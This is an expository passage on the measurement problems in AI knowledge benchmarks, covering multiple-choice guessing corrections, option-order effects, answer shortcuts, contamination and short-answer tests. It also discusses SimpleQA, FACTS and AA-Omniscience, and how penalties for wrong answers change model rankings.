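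Singh and colleagues compared the rankings of 14 models on the whole labelled sample with their rankings on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. On average, 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. The researchers take this as evidence that cultural content distorts rankings. But there are only 792 culturally sensitive questions, against 2,058 others, so rankings based on them would vary more and differ more from those on the whole sample even if cultural content had no effect. The culturally sensitive set also contains far more humanities questions.

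The mix of subjects also affected the scores. Models did better on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others in the full labelled sample, but worse in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language.

### SuperGPQA: more disciplines

MMLU has few questions on fields such as forestry, textile engineering or library science. *SuperGPQA* (2025), from the research group M-A-P with ByteDance and 2077.AI, has 26,529 questions across 285 graduate-level subfields, with at least 50 in each. The questions have 9.67 options on average.

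At first, students at leading Chinese universities chose the sources and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Experts found many of the questions too easy or unreliable, so they took over choosing the sources. Exercise websites were a particular problem because their answers were often wrong. Several leading models gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty reasoning, which suggests that they had trained on those websites. The researchers therefore flagged questions on which models chose the same wrong option, and experts with web access spent more than 30 minutes on each.

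The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the best original score, 61.8%, and GPT-4o scored 44.4%. Balepur and colleagues later tested ten models on a sample of the questions. The models averaged 57% on questions with at most one writing flaw and 45% on the rest. Unclear writing may explain some of this gap, although harder questions may also be harder to write well.

The exam covers subjects unevenly. Science, engineering and medicine supply 77% of the questions, while sociology has only 143 questions. About 42% of the questions require calculation or formal reasoning, but the share is 66% in science and only 1% in history. The overall score can therefore hide what a model knows. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 55.2% overall, well ahead of GPT-4o, but in history it scored 36.8% to GPT-4o's 52.5%.

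### Reasoning in harder exams

Exam designers can make questions harder by asking about more obscure facts or by requiring more steps, and the best-known recent exams rely heavily on the second method. GPQA ("Google-proof Q&A") has 448 questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. A typical question requires someone to recognise which principles apply and combine them correctly. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), highly skilled and well-resourced people from outside the relevant field scored 34%. If most answers had been single facts on a web page, these people should have found them.

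Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert-written questions from 2025, also mixes recall with reasoning. Its largest subject is mathematics, where a model has to work out most answers even if it knows the relevant theorems. Some of its other questions depend on very specialised facts, so the overall score does not separate the two abilities.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, draw on education research to argue that multiple choice is best suited to testing whether someone can recall, understand and apply knowledge. Multiple-choice questions are hard to write for more demanding skills, such as analysing or evaluating an argument. Many of the calculation problems in MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA test whether a model can apply knowledge, since it must both know a formula or method and be able to use it.

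A wrong answer alone does not show whether the model lacked knowledge or reasoned badly. Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, including the model's written reasoning. The experts attributed 39% of the errors to faulty reasoning, 35% to a lack of specific knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. The rest had causes such as misreading the question or not choosing an option.

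## How models score on multiple-choice questions without knowing the answer

A model can get a quarter of the four-option questions on a subject it knows nothing about right by guessing. Scores on exams such as MMLU therefore overstate how many of the answers a model knows. If the model guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer, we can calculate the size of the overstatement from its score.

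### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4

A model that knows 60% of the answers gets a quarter of the other 40% right as well, so it scores 70%. Solving for k gives the usual correction:

k = (score − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

With ten options, 1/10 replaces 1/4. GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9% corresponds to a k of 25%, and GPT-4o's 88.7% to a k of 85%. Guessing helps weak models most, so it narrows the gap between these two from 60 points after the correction to 45 on the exam. The correction can't change the order of models that answer every question, but it helps in comparing exams with different numbers of options.

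Even a corrected score is likely to be too high, because models usually guess better than chance. If the model that knows 60% could also rule out two options on each remaining question, it would score 80%, and the correction would put k at 73%. OLMo 2 picked the right option for about 44% of questions on events after its release, so the correction would credit it with knowing about a quarter of facts it could not have learned.

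Some scoring methods from education collect more than a single choice. In a 2025 critique of the multiple-choice format, Balepur and colleagues describe probability scoring, where test-takers state their confidence in each option, and elimination scoring, where they strike out wrong options until they are unsure. Exams can also penalise wrong answers, as some short-answer tests do.

A simpler way to remove lucky guesses is to ask each question twice. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled MMLU's options and gave a model credit only if it was right in both the original and the shuffled order. The chat version of Llama 3 70B fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma 7B from 51.7% to 38.0%. The researchers took this as a sign that the models are not robust, but guessing alone would produce most of the drop. A model that knows a fraction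 k of the answers and guesses the rest afresh each time would be right twice on k + (1 − k)/16 of the questions. Estimating k from the original scores gives 75.4% for Llama and 39.6% for Gemma. All ten models tested scored within four points of this prediction.

### The order of the options

*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) measured how often the order of the options changes a model's answer. Hanna and Feng took 20 questions from each MMLU subject, 1,140 in all, and rotated the options so that the correct one appeared once in each position. They turned off random sampling. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which a model did not choose the same option in every rotation. The table's column for unknown answers shows 1 − k, where k comes from the guessing correction.

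| Model | Accuracy, in % | Unknown answers, in % | Flip rate, in % | Accuracy by majority vote over the rotations, in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 20.7 | 22.5 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 24.2 | 20.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 34.3 | 31.2 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 61.9 |

For all four models, the flip rate is close to the estimated share of questions whose answers the model doesn't know. A model guessing blindly would flip on almost all of those questions, so the match suggests that the order of the options matters mainly when the model doesn't know the answer.

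If a model changes its answer when the options are reordered, that is better evidence of partial knowledge than of complete ignorance. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B was still right about 44% of the time on the MMLU questions where the order changed its usual answer. A stable answer does not prove knowledge, because the model also gave the same wrong answer in every order on some questions.

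The order of the options hardly affects a model's total score. Taking a majority vote over the rotations raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.8 points. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the options changed the average accuracy of two models on six medical datasets by less than a point. As with the reworded questions that Faghih and colleagues tested, gains on some questions offset losses on others.

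Part of the effect comes from the labels. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models and found that they favour particular option letters, mainly because they give tokens such as "A" extra probability regardless of the option's content. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before it answered, its accuracy became nearly the same for every position of the correct option, but its flip rate stayed at 53%.

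*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) isolates another cause, using questions with 20 options. The researchers identified three candidates per question that the model treated as plausible, then shuffled only the other 17 options, so the candidates kept their positions and letters. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, almost as many as the 17.8% that changed when they shuffled all 20. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 11.0%. Options that a model has nearly ruled out can therefore still affect its answer.

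Hanna and Feng tested only small models, and larger ones may flip their answers less. Some of the flips in the tests may also be noise, because online services don't always return the same answer to the same prompt.

### Answering without the question

A well-made multiple-choice question should be unanswerable from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's training questions if there were any, and otherwise on half of the test questions, using the other half for testing.

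| Benchmark | Chance, in % | Accuracy from the options alone, in % | After the guessing correction, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 | 66 |

A model that saw only the answer options on MMLU-Pro, and none of the questions, would appear to know a third of the answers after the usual correction for guessing. Some options contain obvious clues. In a question about which cell components bacteria lack, the correct option lists six components and is much longer than the rest. In a question about entropy, the correct option is "0", and every other option has the unit J/K.

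MMLU-Pro's higher figure probably comes from the distractors that GPT-4 Turbo added. The correct answers came from exams and textbooks, so a model may learn to tell them from the distractors by their style. Chandak and colleagues got an even higher figure, 61%, on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options.

These results show that the options contain clues, but not that models use them in an ordinary exam. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question may also not need the clues.

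Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) that models can use legitimate means to answer correctly without seeing the question. They gave twelve models only the answer options from 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC (school science questions). All twelve did better than chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

To find out how, the researchers classified the written reasoning behind 180 ARC answers from three of the models. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, discarded false statements or guessed what the question was. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose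 a wrong option.

A model that reconstructs the question still has to know the answer, so it deserves the point. However, the models may have remembered some of the questions from training, although no reconstruction matched an original word for word. Written reasoning also doesn't always accurately show how a model reached its answer. The researchers checked for this in three ways, including planting clues in the options to see whether the reasoning mentioned them, and the reasoning passed all three checks.

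The two studies are compatible. Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a small model of BERT's type, and it did about as well as Qwen3-4B when given only MMLU's answer options. Such a small model is unlikely to reconstruct the missing questions, so the options must contain surface clues. Large models seem to rely on these clues less than their scores without the question suggest.

### An audit of twelve benchmarks

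Balepur and colleagues built this distinction into BenchMarker, their tool for finding flaws in exam questions. It shows GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the options without the question, and flags a shortcut only if their majority vote is correct and the question they infer is not the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models chose correctly from the options alone 83% of the time, but only 6% of the questions had a shortcut. The share of questions with a shortcut was 12% on MMLU and MMLU-Pro.

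BenchMarker also checks whether a question appears online in nearly the same words, and whether it breaks any of the 19 writing rules. It found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, 45% of MMLU's and 24% of MMLU-Pro's. These figures are probably too low, because the automatic search missed many questions that people could find. The researchers then compared the accuracy of ten models on questions with and without each flaw.

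| Flaw | MMLU, with flaw | MMLU, without | Average of 12 benchmarks, with flaw | Average of 12 benchmarks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question appears online | 85% | 75% | 78% | 76% |
| Shortcut in the options | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Two or more writing errors | 77% | 83% | 75% | 84% |

Writing errors had a larger effect on scores than the other flaws did. They lowered scores, presumably because a model that knows the fact can still misread a badly written question. Shortcuts did not raise accuracy on average, which supports the view that models seldom depend on them.

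Models scored ten points higher on MMLU questions found online than on the rest. This looks like memorisation, though questions that many websites copy may also cover better-known material. If the online questions were otherwise no easier, exposure would have added about 4.5 points to the models' overall score. Models did better on the online questions in only four of the twelve benchmarks.

Removing the online questions or those with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models. Removing questions with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first place and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. Some of that change was unrelated to the errors, because removing the same number of questions at random also made these two models swap places.

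### Seeing the fact and seeing the question

People who test a model's knowledge expect it to have seen the facts in training, so only exposure to the test questions themselves counts as contamination. BenchMarker therefore ignores pages that contain a fact but not the question about it.

Many cases fall in between. Balepur and colleagues found many exam questions on flashcard and tutoring sites, and a model that has trained on a flashcard may have learned the fact. But a hundred exam questions on virology are only a sample of the thousands that could be asked. If the training text covers the tested facts unusually well, the score overstates the model's knowledge of the rest of virology, even if the model knows every answer it gives.

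Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training text does not solve this. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions may remain.

Outsiders can seldom inspect the training text, so they look for signs of memorisation. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to restore it. The models reproduced the exact wording 14% of the time on average, from 0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 21% for Qwen3-235B. Knowing the subject is rarely enough to reproduce the wording of a wrong option, so these matches suggest that models have seen some of the questions. They aren't proof, because some options are easy to guess, such as a missing number in a regular series.

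Deliberately training a model on benchmark questions can raise its scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of each of six complete benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 ordinary examples. Most of the benchmarks test mathematics, so the effect on factual questions may differ.

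### MMLU-CF: a rewritten exam

Zhao, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) designed *MMLU-CF* to be an exam like MMLU that models could not have memorised. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites and removed badly formatted ones. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the rest from 0 to 9, and the researchers chose questions mostly around level 6, harder than many in MMLU. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then checked the quality of the questions. The researchers published half of the final 20,000 questions and kept the rest secret.

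Since the original questions were online, the researchers also reworded each one, shuffled its options and, about half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". If the replaced option was the correct one, "None of the other choices" became the right answer.

GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the secret half of the exam, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the exam's difficulty and its freedom from contamination, but their own test of the changes shows that difficulty explains more of it.

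| Version of the MMLU-CF test | GPT-4o, in % | GPT-3.5 Turbo, in % |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged questions | 79.8 | 65.3 |
| Reworded | 78.6 | 63.1 |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9 | 62.8 |
| With "None of the other choices" as well | 73.4 | 58.2 |

GPT-4o scored 8.2 points below its MMLU score before the researchers changed any questions, probably in large part because they had selected harder ones. Rewording and shuffling, which keep the difficulty about the same, lowered the score by another 1.9 points. The added option lowered it by a further 4.5 points. This option makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen it, because the model can no longer just pick the most plausible option and has to be sure that none of the others is right.

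The 1.9 points are the best estimate of how much GPT-4o relied on familiar wording in the new questions, but they don't measure how much of MMLU it had memorised. Zhao and colleagues report that the same changes lowered its score more on MMLU, which suggests greater exposure to that exam, although an unknown part of that drop comes from the added option.

Before the public half of MMLU-CF came out, scores on its two halves differed by less than one point in 96% of cases, and GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both. So if a later model does much better on the public half, it has probably trained on those questions.

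### Grading written answers instead

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the answer options. In their method, *answer matching*, a model answers in its own words, and a grader model compares the response with the reference answer. The grader only has to check whether the two answers mean the same thing, so it doesn't need to be able to answer the question.

To compare methods, the researchers needed a measure of agreement that discounts luck. A grader that judges 60% of answers properly and tosses a coin for the rest would agree with a perfect grader 80% of the time. They therefore used Scott's pi, which has the same form as the guessing correction:

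π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half of the answers are correct, the coin-tossing grader's pi is 0.6. Perfect agreement is 1.

On difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check written answers exactly, agreement between multiple-choice results and the program's results was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, a model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. Answer matching, in which a model grades written answers against a reference answer, reached an agreement of 0.97 with the program even with a very small grader, Qwen3 1.7B. The far larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

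Two of the researchers graded responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand. The best recent model graders agreed with a human about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other, while multiple-choice scoring agreed with the humans much less closely.

This comparison takes written answers as the standard. If a model recognises an answer it cannot produce, it has some knowledge of the fact, but the comparison treats its correct choice as an error in the exam. The low agreement therefore shows that multiple choice is a poor substitute for written answers, but some of the extra points may come from recognition rather than lucky guesses.

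The choice of method also affected the ranking of 17 models. Small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the ranking when they had to write their answers, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model got about 60%. An exam that looks saturated in multiple-choice form may therefore still distinguish between strong models when they have to write their answers.

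### Where multiple choice remains useful

Grading a multiple-choice answer only requires checking a letter, with no second model and no judgement about wording. This saves less money than expected, because models that reason in writing produce longer responses when they have options to consider. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching, which uses a second model to grade written answers, cost no more in total, even with a large grader. But a grading model might wrongly accept a vague response or one that lists several answers, a risk that checking a letter largely avoids. The researchers did not test for such tricks, and they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores together with answer-matching scores.

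Choosing between answers is also a useful ability. In their critique, Balepur and colleagues recommend multiple-choice questions for testing whether a model can recognise a correct factual statement, as it must to grade other models' work or rank search results. They estimate that at most 7% of requests to ChatGPT ask for an evaluation or comparison, so these questions should make up a smaller part of testing than they do now.

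Options also show how precise an answer has to be. "Where is Kampala?" could call for a country, a region or a position on Lake Victoria, but if the options are four countries, the answer must be a country. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague without options or had several right answers. These made up more than half of the total, and many were in law, psychology and history. Designers who want written answers in these subjects will often have to write new questions.

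## Short-answer tests and the treatment of wrong answers

Models rarely guess the right answer by luck when they have no options to choose from, but test designers then need a way to judge whether "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" matches an answer key that lists the actress as Kate Mulgrew. They also have to decide how many points a model should get for "I don't know", and that decision can reverse the models' ranking.

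### Closed-book quizzes

Question-answering systems before 2020 mostly searched for a relevant document and took the answer from it. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, removed the documents and called the task closed-book question answering. Their datasets included TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz league websites, and Natural Questions, a set of web search queries. They fine-tuned Google's T5 on part of each dataset to reply with a short answer.

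Larger versions of T5 did better. On TriviaQA's test set, accuracy rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. Extra training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates hidden raised it further, to 60.5%. On Natural Questions, the same model got 34.8% right, while the best system with access to documents got 41.5%. Fine-tuning on sample questions may have taught T5 which answers are common, as example facts did in cloze tests, so part of these scores may come from better guessing.

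A program accepted an answer only if it matched the key exactly, apart from capitals, articles and punctuation. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers to Natural Questions that the program had rejected and found that only 62% were clearly wrong. In 20 cases, T5 had phrased the right answer differently. In another 20, the key omitted a valid answer, such as Kennedy Space Center for the place where the US launches space shuttles. The other 17 questions, such as who the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland is, had no definite answer without more context. Correcting for these cases raised the estimate of T5's accuracy from about 35% to 57.8%.

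Quiz questions tend to be about well-known subjects. In 2022 Alex Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions from Wikidata triples, to test how much a subject's popularity affects models' accuracy. They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Models did far better on popular subjects than on obscure ones, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Today's much larger models know many obscure facts, as their scores on the harder tiers of IKP show, but popularity still affects how hard a question is.

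### How OpenAI chose the questions for SimpleQA

By 2024, TriviaQA and Natural Questions were so easy for the best models that scores no longer showed which model was better. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 harder questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (the answer is Michio Sugeno).

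Human annotators wrote the questions, each of which had to have a single answer that would not change over time. They could not ask just where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so they had to ask which city or which company. A question about a television character's partner had to name the season.

While writing questions, the annotators saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one of the answers was wrong. A second annotator then answered each remaining question without seeing the first annotator's answer. OpenAI kept the question if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two websites.

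As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader rejected 56 of the answers. The grader was wrong about 15 of these, and the annotator had made a mistake in 13. The other 28 were due to faulty questions, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty.

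Because of this selection, GPT-4o's score of 38.2% does not mean that it gets 38.2% of ordinary factual questions right. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, first reported the low scores as a general weakness of the models and later published a correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which played no part in the selection, got only 28.9% right, so the questions are not difficult only for OpenAI's models.

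### Three grades and an F-score

SimpleQA's grader, a ChatGPT model, marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and a suggestion to look it up online counts as not attempted. The response "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect because it includes a wrong name, even though it is hedged.

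Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages. One is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the other is the share of its attempted answers that are correct. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted,

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An unanswered question adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer, so it lowers the score, but by less than an error does. The last column of the table instead shows correct answers minus wrong answers, as a percentage of all questions.

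| SimpleQA, in % | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 29.3 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

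GPT-4o gave over seven times as many correct answers as Claude 3 Haiku, but it ranks below Haiku in the last column because it hardly ever declined to answer. The F-score, which puts GPT-4o well ahead, is therefore a better measure of how much a model knows, while the last column is more useful for judging whether to trust an answer the model gives.

The F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model gains on average by answering whenever it is at least 50% sure, but the formula implies a lower threshold. Answering a question instead of declining it adds 1 to the denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, that threshold is about 19%.

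Wei and colleagues describe a fixed penalty for errors as a way to close this loophole, although the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. If each error subtracted nine points, a model would have to get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero, and none of the models they tested came close to that.

To decline at the right moments, a model must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. When the researchers asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. The researchers also asked models the same question 100 times. How often a model repeated an answer was a better guide to that answer's accuracy, and for o1-preview the two roughly matched. A model's answers can therefore contain usable information about its uncertainty even when its stated confidence is inaccurate.

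### A cleaner set of 1,000 questions

SimpleQA contains many near-duplicates. For example, 119 of its questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded, so knowledge of this one subject could change a model's score by 2.7 points. In 2025 researchers at Google reduced the set to 1,000 questions and called it *SimpleQA Verified*. The table shows the size of the set and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on it after each step.

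| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in % |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Removal of similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Removal of questions from sites that restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance of answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Repair or removal of questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
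| Acceptable ranges for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removal of the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The final score is almost the same as the original only because two changes largely offset each other. Resolving conflicts between sources and accepting approximate numbers raised the score by 4.4 points, so the model had probably been losing points to a faulty or overly strict answer key. The researchers then removed questions that leading models all got right, to leave room for future progress, which lowered the score by 2.8 points.

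At the sixth step, the researchers discarded 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because their answers were unclear or conflicting. OpenAI's estimate for the original set was only 3%. The two figures rest on different standards, but the way the researchers selected questions probably also contributed to the difference. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This method picks out faulty questions as well as hard ones, because models tend to fail a question with a wrong answer key however much they know.

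The same preference may have put the models that helped select the questions, and their successors, at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, which helped select them, had an F-score 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors of another model that helped, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. The average over all the models hardly changed, and o4-mini gained 2.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose predecessor also took part in the selection, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance.

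In the original tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 50.9% and Claude Opus 4 19.2%. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 64.5% of the questions but got 54.1% of those it attempted right, about the same as GPT-5. Scores have risen since. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With access to search, models answer almost all the questions correctly.

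### FACTS Parametric

For the closed-book part of the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflect what many users want to know, then kept those on the least common topics. One question is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which is widely assumed to be in models' training data, so a wrong answer is more likely to mean that a model failed to store or recall the fact than that the fact was missing from the data.

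Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions with a search tool, and the researchers kept those for which a Wikipedia page supported its answer. Five models with downloadable parameters then tried the questions without tools, and the researchers discarded every question that any of the five answered correctly. Three people checked each remaining question and its answer. The researchers used none of the closed models on the leaderboard to select questions by difficulty, which avoids the problem GPT-4o had with *SimpleQA Verified*.

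Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 76.4%. OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%). But GPT-5 declined more questions (13.3% against 1.9%) and was right on a larger share of those it attempted (64.3% against 58.2%), so it had the higher F-score. GPT-5 mini scored only 16.0%, largely because it declined 67.6% of the questions. It was right on about half of those it answered.

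Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the answers, which could favour Google's own models. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel that included o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first on *SimpleQA Verified*, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so bias in the grading is unlikely to explain its strong result.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

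Like most benchmarks, FACTS uses accuracy as its main measure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages models to make things up. The same researchers developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Suppose a model is 40% sure that a museum opened in 1974. If a correct answer earns one point and an error costs nothing, answering earns 0.4 points on average and declining earns nothing. If an error costs one point, answering earns

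0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

so the model should decline. In general, with a penalty of L points, answering pays if the model's confidence is above L / (1 + L).

| Points off for an error | Expected score at 40% confidence | Score for declining | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.4 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −5.0 | 0 | 90% |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model can't raise its expected score by declining to answer, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and found only one that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

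On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5 mini −4.8.

According to Kalai and colleagues, models start out prone to such errors because of how they learn. A model can infer the rules of spelling from many examples, but it can't infer a person's birthday from other facts about them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This fits the PopQA results, since facts about obscure subjects are the most likely to appear only once. Further training can teach a model to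 decline to answer, but it will then score worse on a benchmark that measures accuracy.

The researchers demonstrated this on SimpleQA by having each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and decline to answer if they did not. This safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 points per question with one point deducted for each error. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that reduces errors.

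To remove this conflict, Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which states the scoring rule in the question, for example a three-point penalty for each error. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. It also raised accuracy slightly when there was no penalty, but in that case the researchers had changed it to choose the better of the two answers instead of declining. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

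The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy discourages a particular safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much benchmarks contribute to hallucination in practice. GPT-5 mini and several Claude models often decline to answer even though most benchmarks reward guessing, so their developers evidently have goals besides high scores. Open rubrics are somewhat artificial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers.

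### AA-Omniscience: one point off for an error

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses such a penalty in its benchmark. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than answering wrongly. It does not state the exact penalty.

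A grader model classifies each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The benchmark's index is

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The score ranges from −100, if every answer is wrong, to 100, if every answer is correct. An answer is partially correct if it is close to the right answer but not precise enough, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. Partially correct answers count the same as unanswered questions.

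A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, 20 incorrectly and 5 partially correctly, and declines the other 25, has an index of 30. A model that answers all 100 and gets 55 right and 45 wrong has an index of only 10, although it gave more correct answers. A model that declines everything scores 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests. The most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

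In that first round, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index with 4.8, although its accuracy was only 36%. The difference lies in what the models did when they didn't have the correct answer. Jackson and colleagues define the *hallucination rate* as

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. It was 81% for GPT-5, which implies an index of about −10. The rate is easily mistaken for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. A model with 90 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 refusals has a hallucination rate of 80%, although a user would get a wrong answer to only 8 of 100 questions.

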